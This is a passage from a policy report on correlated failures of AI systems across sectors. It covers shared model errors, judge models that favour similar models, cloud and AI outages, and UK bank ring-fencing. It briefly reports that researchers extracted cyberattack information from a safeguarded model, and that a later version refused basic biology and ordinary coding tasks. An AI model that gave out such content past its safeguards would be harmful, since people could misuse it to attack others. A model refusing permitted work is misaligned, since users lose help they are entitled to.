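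The programs' failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allows. Pairs of programs shared more failures than expected by chance, by an average of 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on unusual ones. If AI models in real sectors behave the same way, separate models would give the least protection in an emergency, when conditions are unusual. But this is an extrapolation from contest problems, and real emergencies may differ more from one sector to another.

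No combination of models scored higher than the best single model. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while the better model in that pair scored 0.98 on its own. As in the beta-factor arithmetic, separate models help less if they are also less reliable. A hospital that had to give up the best model for the sake of variety might fail more often.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most of those failures came from relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout. Two models can therefore share a weakness even if they fail on different test inputs.

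### Errors shared between companies' models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. One dataset contained answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two models agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

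The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, whereas β measures how often a second model fails when the first one does. The figure does not mean that β is 0.6, because two models could choose the same wrong answer whenever they both failed but rarely fail on the same question. If a hospital's model and a bank's model fail at the same moment, it also matters little whether they make the same mistake.

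Coming from the same company made surprisingly little difference. In the dataset of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. In the larger dataset, the difference was 7 points. Accuracy mattered more than a shared company in the 71-model dataset, where a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with a 5-point increase in agreement. Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors, and a law that separated sectors only by company could leave much of the overlap in errors.

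A regulator who counts suppliers can also miss how similar two companies' products are. A model from Google and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

The same team simulated what this overlap could mean for job applicants. Each of 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used one model, three quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. If each firm ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20 per cent, far lower than with a single model but well above the independent result. Some of that 20 per cent may be people whom every sensible recruiter would reject, so not all of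 the gap from the independent result should count as error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether the overlap grows as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time are both right on 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

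similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their version also uses the probability a model gives to each answer, so two models that give different wrong answers do not count as agreeing. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other in all 14 subjects of one of the two tests.

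This agrees with the trading experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, but Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Their stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other companies' models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. A multiple-choice question has a few wrong answers chosen to be tempting, and a capable model may be more likely to pick the most plausible of them. A program can fail in many more ways. The evidence does not yet support a general claim that better models will have a higher β.

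Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. If a regulator used the energy sector's model to audit the banks' model, the audit would therefore be less independent than the separation of the sectors suggests.

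The main figure from a study of forecasting is weak evidence of even more overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because every model's error includes the same outcome, the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75.

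Better evidence from the same study is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters on the same website had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, and found none. However, the test was unlikely to detect a small effect, and the website attracts unusually skilled forecasters.

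Models from different companies resemble each other partly because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) reported that groups of models distilled from a common teacher shared more weaknesses than the groups of models they came from. A law that required different weights, or even different suppliers, would not address this unless it also covered the source of the training data.

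### What counts as independent

Most of these experiments compare the number of shared errors with the number expected from independent models, so the result depends on how the researchers define independence. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that this choice can make the apparent similarity almost disappear. The objection comes from within the field, since Nikhil Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

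The main problem is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 95 per cent of easy questions and 45 per cent of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of each. Even if the models are independent on every question, both will be wrong on about 15 per cent of the test, because their errors cluster on the hard questions. Each model is wrong on 30 per cent of questions overall, so multiplying their error rates would predict only 9 per cent.

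Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice answers with a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each possible answer to each question. The probability that model j judges answer i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the answer is to judge, aᵢ is how much ability matters in judging it, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Once the baseline allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

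But a baseline of this kind can also hide real similarity. If almost every model in the data gives the same wrong answer because they all learned from the same misleading web pages, the method will attribute all of their agreement to the question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues show this with OpenAI's models, which looked nearly uncorrelated when analysed alone but visibly correlated once the comparison included models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent. For the dataset of mostly commercial models, they could not tell whether the similarity was absent or hidden.

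Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They split the questions by difficulty and found similar overlap in each group, with only a slight rise for the hardest. This is evidence against difficulty explaining all of the overlap, but it is not conclusive, because they ranked whole questions and did not account for how tempting each wrong answer was.

The objection casts doubt on the size of the headline figures, including the 60 per cent agreement on wrong answers and the 44 per cent of the voting gain, because both come from baselines that treat all questions or test inputs alike. It also applies to the 1986 experiment, which treated every input as equally likely to cause a failure. It matters much less for comparisons between groups that faced the same problems. Difficulty cannot easily explain why groups of programs from one model gained less from voting than groups from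 several, and Nogueira and colleagues confirmed that difference problem by problem. Difficulty also cannot explain away the geometry fault, which is visible in the code.

A legislator needs to know the cause of a shared failure to choose a remedy, but not to judge the danger. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the reason for a joint failure makes no difference to whoever relies on the programs. In the example above, both models are wrong on 15 per cent of the questions, whatever the cause. If the cause is shared training data, a rule requiring different data could lower that figure. If the questions are simply hard, changing suppliers would not help, and better models or human checks would be needed.

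### Which differences between models matter

If a different company name is not enough, a rule requiring separate models needs another test of difference. Tieman and Markou (2026) offer one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compared 38 models. To account for question difficulty, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often each pair should share a wrong answer.

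Their measure uses file compression. The researchers join two models' responses to the same open-ended prompt and compress the result, as when making a zip file. If the joined text compresses much better than the responses do separately, the models use similar patterns. The researchers then repeat the process with the characters of each response shuffled, and remove the part of the original result that the shuffled text predicts. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the writing, not just its length or choice of characters.

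Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated families of test questions. The correlation was negative for all ten families and averaged −0.216, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held the structural difference fixed. Two models can therefore express different opinions and still fail alike, so a regulator should not judge variety by whether models disagree when asked the same question.

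The practical effect was modest. When five models voted, groups chosen for structural difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy. The measure needs only a model's responses, so a regulator could apply it without access to the model's weights. But it wouldn't show a developer how to build a model that fails differently.

Kim and colleagues found more agreement on errors between models with the same base architecture (the network's basic design) and between models of similar size. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose faster with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions. They suspect that developers use similar data for this tuning. That would fit Cohen and colleagues' theoretical result that shared data can defeat the purpose of having several models.

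The evidence on architecture is less clear. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba, which has an unusual architecture, with conventional models of about the same accuracy, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough. But it may help. In their results, the tuned version of Falcon Mamba had a similarity score of 0.07 with a Llama model, while a conventional Falcon model scored 0.17 with the same one. They compared too few models to settle the question, but the difference is a reason to test it properly.

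### When agents react alike

Wrong answers on a test are evidence about common-cause failure, but they provide little evidence about common response, where no system malfunctions. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published that May in a European Central Bank bulletin, simulated common response more directly. AI agents held shares in an investment fund and had to decide whether to withdraw their money. If too many withdrew, the fund would fail, and those who stayed could lose everything.

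The simulation compared two kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of each action by trying it repeatedly. These agents all withdrew, even when the fund was healthy. Each time an agent stayed and the fund failed, it lowered its estimate of the value of staying. Withdrawing gave a small but certain return, so the agents learned to prefer it and then had few chances to discover that staying was often better. The researchers compare this to a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold stoves too.

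The second kind were language models that read a description of the situation and reasoned about it. They never withdrew from a healthy fund. When the fund's condition was middling, some withdrew and others stayed, although the agents were identical and had the same instructions. In that range, economic theory allows two outcomes, everyone staying or everyone withdrawing, because it is sensible for each agent to do what the others do. The instructions didn't indicate which outcome to expect, so the agents guessed differently.

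Using the same model therefore did not guarantee the same action. The Q-learning agents each learned from their own experience and still converged on a harmful choice, while copies of the same language model chose differently. A rule requiring each bank to train its own trading agent might not prevent a run if all the agents learned by the same method under the same conditions. Separating AI systems by sector would help even less, since all the agents in this example are investors.

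When Anand and colleagues gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' expectations became more alike and they took the same action. The private information gave each model a reason to expect one outcome over the other. Varied information therefore does not always make behaviour more varied. However, the simulation is a simple game with one decision, whereas real investors also face trading limits, supervisors and news about what others are doing.

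### From test questions to different sectors

In nearly all the experiments on shared errors, every model received the same input. A hospital's model that reads scans and a grid operator's model that forecasts electricity demand would almost never receive the same input, and they would not work from the same specification. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often ordinary mistakes would cause two sectors to fail together.

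A shared weakness found in the laboratory leads to a joint failure across sectors only if something triggers it in both at about the same time, such as an attack, a widely shared document or a change in the world that neither model's training covered. Suppose a hospital and a bank have separate models with the same weakness, and one input in a million triggers it. If each organisation handles 1,000 inputs a day, each will have a failure about once every three years. If the triggers arrive independently, both will fail on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. But an attacker who discovers the trigger can send it to both on the same day.

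Tieman and Markou found that the way two models answered open-ended prompts predicted their shared errors in unrelated subjects. This is a little evidence that overlap between models extends beyond a single task, and it makes it more plausible that two similar models would have common weaknesses in medicine and in banking. But both models in each pair answered the same test questions. A closer test of the proposed law would give one model medical tasks and the other financial ones, expose both to the same kind of disturbance, and count how often both failed, but none of these studies did that.

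The experiments also test models or programs, not whole organisations. They leave out the doctor who checks the model's advice, the backup that takes over when the model stops responding, and failures of the data centre, the network or the company that supplies the model. A value of β estimated from test questions could be too high for wrong answers, because people may catch them before they do harm, and too low for outages if both models run on the same cloud service.

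Experiments can reveal a shared fault much more easily than they can rule one out. Writing for NASA, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two models fail together on fewer than one input in a billion, a tester would need to run about three billion representative inputs without a joint failure. The tester would have to start again whenever either company released a new model.

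## Outages and surveys of shared dependence

AI systems also depend on data centres, networks and software suppliers. When one of these fails, many organisations can lose service at once, as happened in four outages since 2024. One began at CrowdStrike, which makes security software, another at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, and a third at Cloudflare, which carries and filters website traffic. The fourth hit three AI companies on the same morning.

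| Outage | Cause | Duration | Who lost service | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 99% of machines back within ten days | Airlines, banks, health care | About 8.5 million devices |
| AWS, October 2025 | Automatic processes deleted a database's internet address | About 14.5 hours | Slack, Snapchat, Signal and others | Mainly one region of AWS's cloud |
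| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized data file for a bot detector | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others | Most of Cloudflare's core traffic |
| AI services, September 2026 | Data-centre failure, routing error and an unspecified infrastructure fault | From about half an hour to 3.5 hours | Users of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT | Over 35,000 US complaints about ChatGPT |

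No company traced its failure to the behaviour of an AI model. The outages are still relevant to AI, because a hospital's AI system stops working if either the model or the network connecting to it fails. The last column is a poor measure of harm, since a postponed surgery may count no more than a slow-loading website.

### Updates that reach everyone at once

CrowdStrike's software runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of attack. In February 2024 the company released a version in which one part of the program was designed to receive 21 values but another part supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch did no harm at first because every earlier detection rule of this type, including those used in testing, accepted any value in the 21st position. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that checked that position.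 Windows computers that received it tried to read the missing value and crashed.

The crashes disrupted airlines, banking and health care, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) puts the number of devices affected at 8.5 million. Many of these machines had probably carried the flaw for months and failed together only when the same trigger reached them all.

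Staggered updates would have contained the damage. If banks had received the July rule a day after airlines, CrowdStrike could have withdrawn it before any bank's computers crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun to send such rules to larger and larger groups of machines and to let customers choose when they receive them. Using a different security supplier in each sector would also have kept the failure to one sector. Some variety in operating systems did help, because computers running Linux or macOS do not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

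Limiting what CrowdStrike's software could do would have been a harder choice. The software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its failure brought down the whole computer. But CrowdStrike argues that kernel access lets the software see attacks across the system and block malicious programs that start before the user's programs do. A law that restricted an AI security agent in the same way might make its failures less severe but also weaken its protection.

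Cloudflare's outage also began with a file sent to its entire network at once. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each website visitor is to be a bot. The model relies on a file that lists which features of a visit to consider, and Cloudflare rebuilds and distributes this file every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The software that routes traffic had room for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit and the software crashed (Cloudflare, 2025).

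Staggering the rollout would have had a bigger drawback for Cloudflare than for CrowdStrike. Cloudflare distributes the file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. If hospitals received it an hour after banks, every new kind of bot would have an extra hour to attack hospitals.

The outage also showed that running different software does not always protect against bad data. Cloudflare happened to be moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and both the old and new versions failed because they used the same faulty file. The new version returned error pages. The old one stayed up but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. Two AI models from different companies could likewise both fail if they looked up facts in the same corrupted database.

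The customers that lost service included both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet performance. A hospital that used one and a bank that used the other could therefore have lost their AI at the same time. To prevent this, a law that separated sectors by AI provider would also have to cover the network companies those providers rely on.

### An outage that spread inside one company

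AWS divides its cloud into regions, each with its own data centres. The October 2025 outage started in the Northern Virginia region, in the system that updates the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that applies new addresses, so that updates would continue if one failed.

The fault began when one of these copies ran unusually late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the automation could not repair the original defect, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

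Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the failure had already spread. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depended on DynamoDB. When the database returned, the system tried to re-register so many servers at once that its requests expired before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. After engineers cleared that problem, a backlog of network settings built up, and automatic health checks then began to remove equipment that was working properly. The original fault accounted for about three hours of the outage and its consequences for more than eleven, so the outage was mostly a case of contagion.

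The outage spread between AWS's own services rather than between customers, so separating customers by sector would not have stopped it. Putting sectors in different regions would have helped much more. Customers who kept copies of their data elsewhere could still reach them, and servers that were already running in Virginia stayed healthy. The companies that lost service mostly provide communication and office software. They include Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), and Signal, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. But AWS also runs call centres for other businesses, and people who called them heard busy tones or silence.

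For about an hour and a half, some customers of an AWS data service could not run queries in any region, because the service checked their accounts in Virginia. A regulator could miss a dependency like this one when approving a plan to keep banks and hospitals in different regions.

After the outage, AWS switched off the address automation worldwide. Other regions therefore probably had the same flaw but had not yet met the conditions that triggered it, whereas CrowdStrike's customers shared both a flaw and its trigger.

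### Three AI companies down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some of their users within two hours of one another. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that errors began at about 13:23 UTC in Anthropic's Claude and at 13:30 in Grok. Errors in OpenAI's ChatGPT began at 14:43 and lasted 34 minutes, and more errors followed later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Claude recovered by 16:16 and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

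The Claude and Grok outages may have shared a cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres. Grok was to keep running on a separate machine, Colossus 2. But Anthropic's agreements cover both, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier, so the link remains unconfirmed. OpenAI blamed its own routing error.

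The timing offers some further evidence. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages are common but that losing all three services at once is unusual. As an invented example, suppose each service had 50 two-hour outages a year, all for unrelated reasons. Any two services would then be down together about once a year, but all three only about once in 50 years. If the Memphis failure explains both the Claude and Grok outages, only OpenAI's has to be a coincidence. With these figures, the chance of an unrelated outage overlapping a given three-hour period is about 3 per cent.

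That makes a shared cause for Claude and Grok more plausible, though the argument is sensitive to the invented figures. If outages were twice as frequent, a triple coincidence would be eight times as likely. Unexpected coincidences also happen. During Cloudflare's outage, the company's status page went down too, although it ran on someone else's infrastructure. Some of the staff suspected an attack, but the two failures turned out to be unrelated.

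Whatever the cause, separating sectors by provider would not have helped that morning. If the banks had used Claude, the hospitals Grok and the power companies ChatGPT, all three would have had trouble at the same time, for about half an hour. Separate hosting might have spared either the banks or the hospitals, but a regulator would have needed to know that a model company may rent its computers from a competitor.

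The effects were probably less severe than the word "outage" suggests. The services returned more errors than usual but did not fail for everyone. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT, but it is not clear from these whether any hospital or bank had to stop work. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged an incident, so an organisation that could switch to Gemini may have carried on working.

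### A government order as a common cause

An AI model can also become unavailable in several sectors without any computer failing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Researchers at Amazon then used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

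On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and disabled both models for every customer that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this the "net effect" of the order. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the company's other models, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

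Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. It said that the government's letter gave no details, and that the method it believed officials were worried about had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It added that other companies' public models could find the same flaws without any trick to get around their safeguards. Kahn also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous.

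On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. On 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic now sent some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the returned model also refused basic biology questions and some ordinary coding tasks. Any deployer that had tested Fable 5 in early June, whatever its sector, would have had to test it again.

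The order covered only foreign nationals, but US citizens lost access as well. Anthropic did not explain this in detail, but the likely reason is that it could not reliably check every user's nationality within hours. It could not have relied on its customers to do so either, because US hospitals and banks also employ foreigners.

An earlier dispute had a narrower effect because the affected customers were easy to identify. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required the military to stop using its models and barred contractors from using them in government work. The parties to a defence contract are known, so other customers could keep using Claude. Similarly, on 26 June Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 for named organisations before it could restore it for everyone.

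Separation by sector would have limited the effects of the June suspension, even though sectors don't match nationalities. If Anthropic had supplied only banks, only banks would have lost Fable 5. If each sector had used a model with different weights, the order would have affected only the sectors using the two models it named. Separate hosting would not have helped, because customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for its return.

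Models limited to a narrower range of tasks might have avoided the order, because the government's concern was hacking and a hospital's model might not need to search software for weaknesses. But a government may be more willing to suspend a model that only one sector depends on. If officials had applied the same standard to every company's models, as Anthropic warned they logically could, using a different provider for each sector would not have protected any of them.

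For each of the five events, the table below shows whether the sector divisions from the start of the report would have kept the failure to one sector.

| Event | Provider firm | Model weights | Hosting and update schedule | Data and agent connections | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly, with less access to the computer |
| AWS outage | Only if the rule covered cloud companies | No | Mostly, with separate regions | No | No |
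| Cloudflare outage | Only if the rule covered network companies | No | Yes, but with slower protection from bots | Only if each sector had its own database | No |
| AI outages, September 2026 | No | No | Possibly, for Claude and Grok | No | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension | Yes | Yes | No | No | Possibly |

Separate hosting and staggered updates, the seemingly more modest rule, would have helped in most of the four outages, while different model weights would not have contained any of them. A legislator mainly worried about outages could therefore start with that rule and leave sectors free to use the same model. The suspension is the exception, because no arrangement of servers helps when a provider has to withdraw its product. A provider's bankruptcy would pose a similar problem.

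### How many firms share a supplier

The damage from a failed supplier depends partly on how many organisations rely on it, and the most detailed figures come from UK finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms already used AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the survey covered 118 firms and that outside suppliers provided a third of their AI uses, up from 17 per cent two years earlier.

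The same firms depended more heavily on a few cloud companies than on a few model companies. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reports that the three most common suppliers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers. If the top three had equal shares, two randomly chosen mentions of a cloud provider would both name the same top-three company about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for model providers. Unequal shares would raise both figures. The survey results count mentions, so a bank that runs its whole fraud department on one model counts the same as a bank that uses the model to summarise emails.

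Foundation models accounted for 17 per cent of AI uses in the survey, so a fault that disabled every foundation model at once would have left about five in six uses running, except any that depended on one indirectly. That share has probably fallen since 2024, because companies have adopted these models quickly. The regulators ran a new survey until 31 July 2026 (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026).

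Many firms may not know what they depend on. Finextra reports that nearly half of the firms that used AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, partly because they relied on outside suppliers. Surveys of such firms will tend to miss their suppliers' own suppliers. A customer of Anthropic, for example, might not have known about the computing centre in Memphis.

The European Central Bank took up the same concern in November 2026 in Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, which examined AI use by banks and asset managers. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that a shared technology could expose institutions to the same risks even if they used it for different tasks. This matters for separation by sector because banks and hospitals differ mainly in their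 tasks. The paper also warned that banks depend on AI indirectly, through borrowers whose businesses AI is changing. It called for better data on AI use and closer oversight of critical suppliers.

Outside finance, the figures in the paper mostly measure whether companies use AI, not whose AI they use. About 20 per cent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from about 13.5 per cent a year before. In the United States, use was higher in information technology, finance and professional services than in manufacturing. According to the paper, such surveys define AI differently and question different groups, so readers cannot safely combine them to rank countries or industries.

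It also reports that the share of task-related conversations on Claude's website in which the user handed over the work, instead of doing it with the model, rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent that August. If organisations also hand over more of their work, fewer employees will be able to notice when a shared model makes a mistake. The figures cover one product and are more than a year old.

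Worldwide figures show market concentration but not which organisations would fail together. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research finding that closed models, which users can reach only through their owners, account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. It adds that three companies control roughly two thirds of the world's cloud computing. The closed-model share would be the same whether one company supplied all the closed models or ten companies split them equally, but the risks would be very different. Anyone writing a rule to separate AI systems by sector would need to know how many hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same model, which none of these figures shows.

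Brookings also describes a case in which one company's decision affected many deployers even though nothing had broken. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications needed costly adjustments.

### Shared mistakes that nobody reports

Outages are easy to find because users complain within minutes and companies publish explanations, but a wrong decision may look normal. If a shared model began to underestimate the risk of a certain kind of loan or overlook a certain kind of tumour, each bank or hospital would see a few bad results and might blame bad luck. The evidence from outages therefore probably understates the value of using models with different weights, which protects mainly against such shared mistakes.

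In a rare example of such a mistake, Cloudflare's old software classified every visitor as a bot for hours without producing an error message. Engineers were already looking for a fault because the new software had crashed. If all customers had still been on the old version, the first sign might have been an unexplained drop in visitors, limited to websites that blocked bots.

The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen drew a similar distinction in a study published in November 2026. As Cueto reports, they use "concentration" for reliance on the same supplier, where one disruption affects many organisations at once. "Correlation" means that systems that look separate fail alike because they share data, design or ways of making decisions. They expect correlated failures to emerge slowly, through insurance claims, complaints and lawsuits at organisations with no obvious connection.

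The study sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The mildest zone covers limited losses that ordinary insurance can cover. A second covers risks with a known cause that could strike many companies at once, a description that fits the CrowdStrike failure. A third covers errors that are hard to explain, with unclear liability, and the last covers system-wide risks whose size and causes nobody can determine in advance.

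These zones are based on judgement. The researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, but did not measure how often AI systems fail together. An insurer's executives know a lot about how losses spread, but they also sell protection against those losses, and most of the interviewees worked for the same company.

The study suggests that a regulator could watch for rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions, which might be early signs that insurers no longer consider a risk manageable. In August 2026, insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, with little sign of new exclusions, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites. This is mild evidence against an immediate crisis, although insurers can misprice a risk that has not yet produced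 many claims.

Published outages also cannot supply a value for β, the common-cause share of failures. Suppose a bank's AI fails 20 times in a year, and two of those times a hospital's AI fails simultaneously from the same cause. The bank's β is then 0.1. The two joint failures would probably make the news, but the other 18 might appear only in the bank's own records. Without those records, nobody could tell whether β was 0.1 or 1.

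## Did bank ring-fencing contain contagion?

Outage records provide little information about how often AI systems fail together, but regulators have decades of experience with rules that separate companies to stop one's failure from causing another's. No UK banking group's investment bank has failed since the UK's ring-fencing rules took full effect in 2019, so the best statistical evidence on them measures how safe lenders believe ring-fenced banks to be. A few other separations, in banking and in the electricity industry, were in place when a company on one side failed.

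### What lenders charge a ring-fenced bank

*The ring-fencing bonus* (Erten, Neamţu and Thanassoulis, 2026) studied interest rates on sterling repo loans. In a repo, a bank sells government bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back, usually the next day, for slightly more. The difference in price is the interest. The lender holds the bonds until then, so it would lose little if the bank failed. But it would still have the trouble of selling them, so lenders charge slightly more to banks they consider risky.

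The rate on a loan also depends on the day's market and on how badly the lender wants somewhere to put its cash. To remove these influences, the researchers used confidential Bank of England records of about 2.4 million loans, which identify both sides. On an average day, a lender dealt with 44 per cent of the banks in the market, so they could compare what the same lender charged different banks on the same day. In simplified form, their equation is

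rate = b × F + lender-and-day effect + other factors

F is 1 if the borrower belongs to a ring-fenced group and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the difference they wanted to measure. Suppose a pension fund lends to a ring-fenced group at 0.241 per cent and to another bank at 0.250 per cent on the same afternoon. The fund's general willingness to lend and market conditions are the same for both loans, so they cannot explain the gap. The other factors include the type of bond and, in some versions, each bank's lasting characteristics, so that the low rates of a bank that has always borrowed cheaply aren't attributed to ring-fencing.

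Ring-fenced groups borrowed at rates 3.5 per cent (not percentage points) below the median. According to the working paper, Erten, Neamţu and Thanassoulis (2024), the median rate was 0.25 per cent and the discount was 0.885 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). That saves a bank about £24 on an overnight loan of £100 million.

The discount came from the retail subsidiary, which borrowed at about 10 per cent below the median (7.4 per cent in the working paper). Rates for the rest of the group barely changed, which suggests that ring-fencing did not make the retail bank safer by shifting risk onto its sister companies.

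The discount grew during the Covid crisis, reaching 12 per cent for ring-fenced groups and 58 per cent for their retail subsidiaries when the UK announced its first lockdown in March 2020. These percentages exaggerate the change, because the Bank of England cut its main interest rate from 0.75 to 0.1 per cent that month, and the same discount is a larger share of a lower rate. An earlier draft, Thanassoulis, Erten and Neamtu (2022), gives the discounts in basis points.

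| Month in 2020 | Whole group | Retail subsidiary | Rest of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| March | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| May | 1.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| August | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

By this measure the discount roughly doubled in March, and by August the retail subsidiaries had lost most of their discount. The retail subsidiary did only a fifth to a quarter of a group's repo borrowing, so the figures for the whole group stay close to those for the rest of the group.

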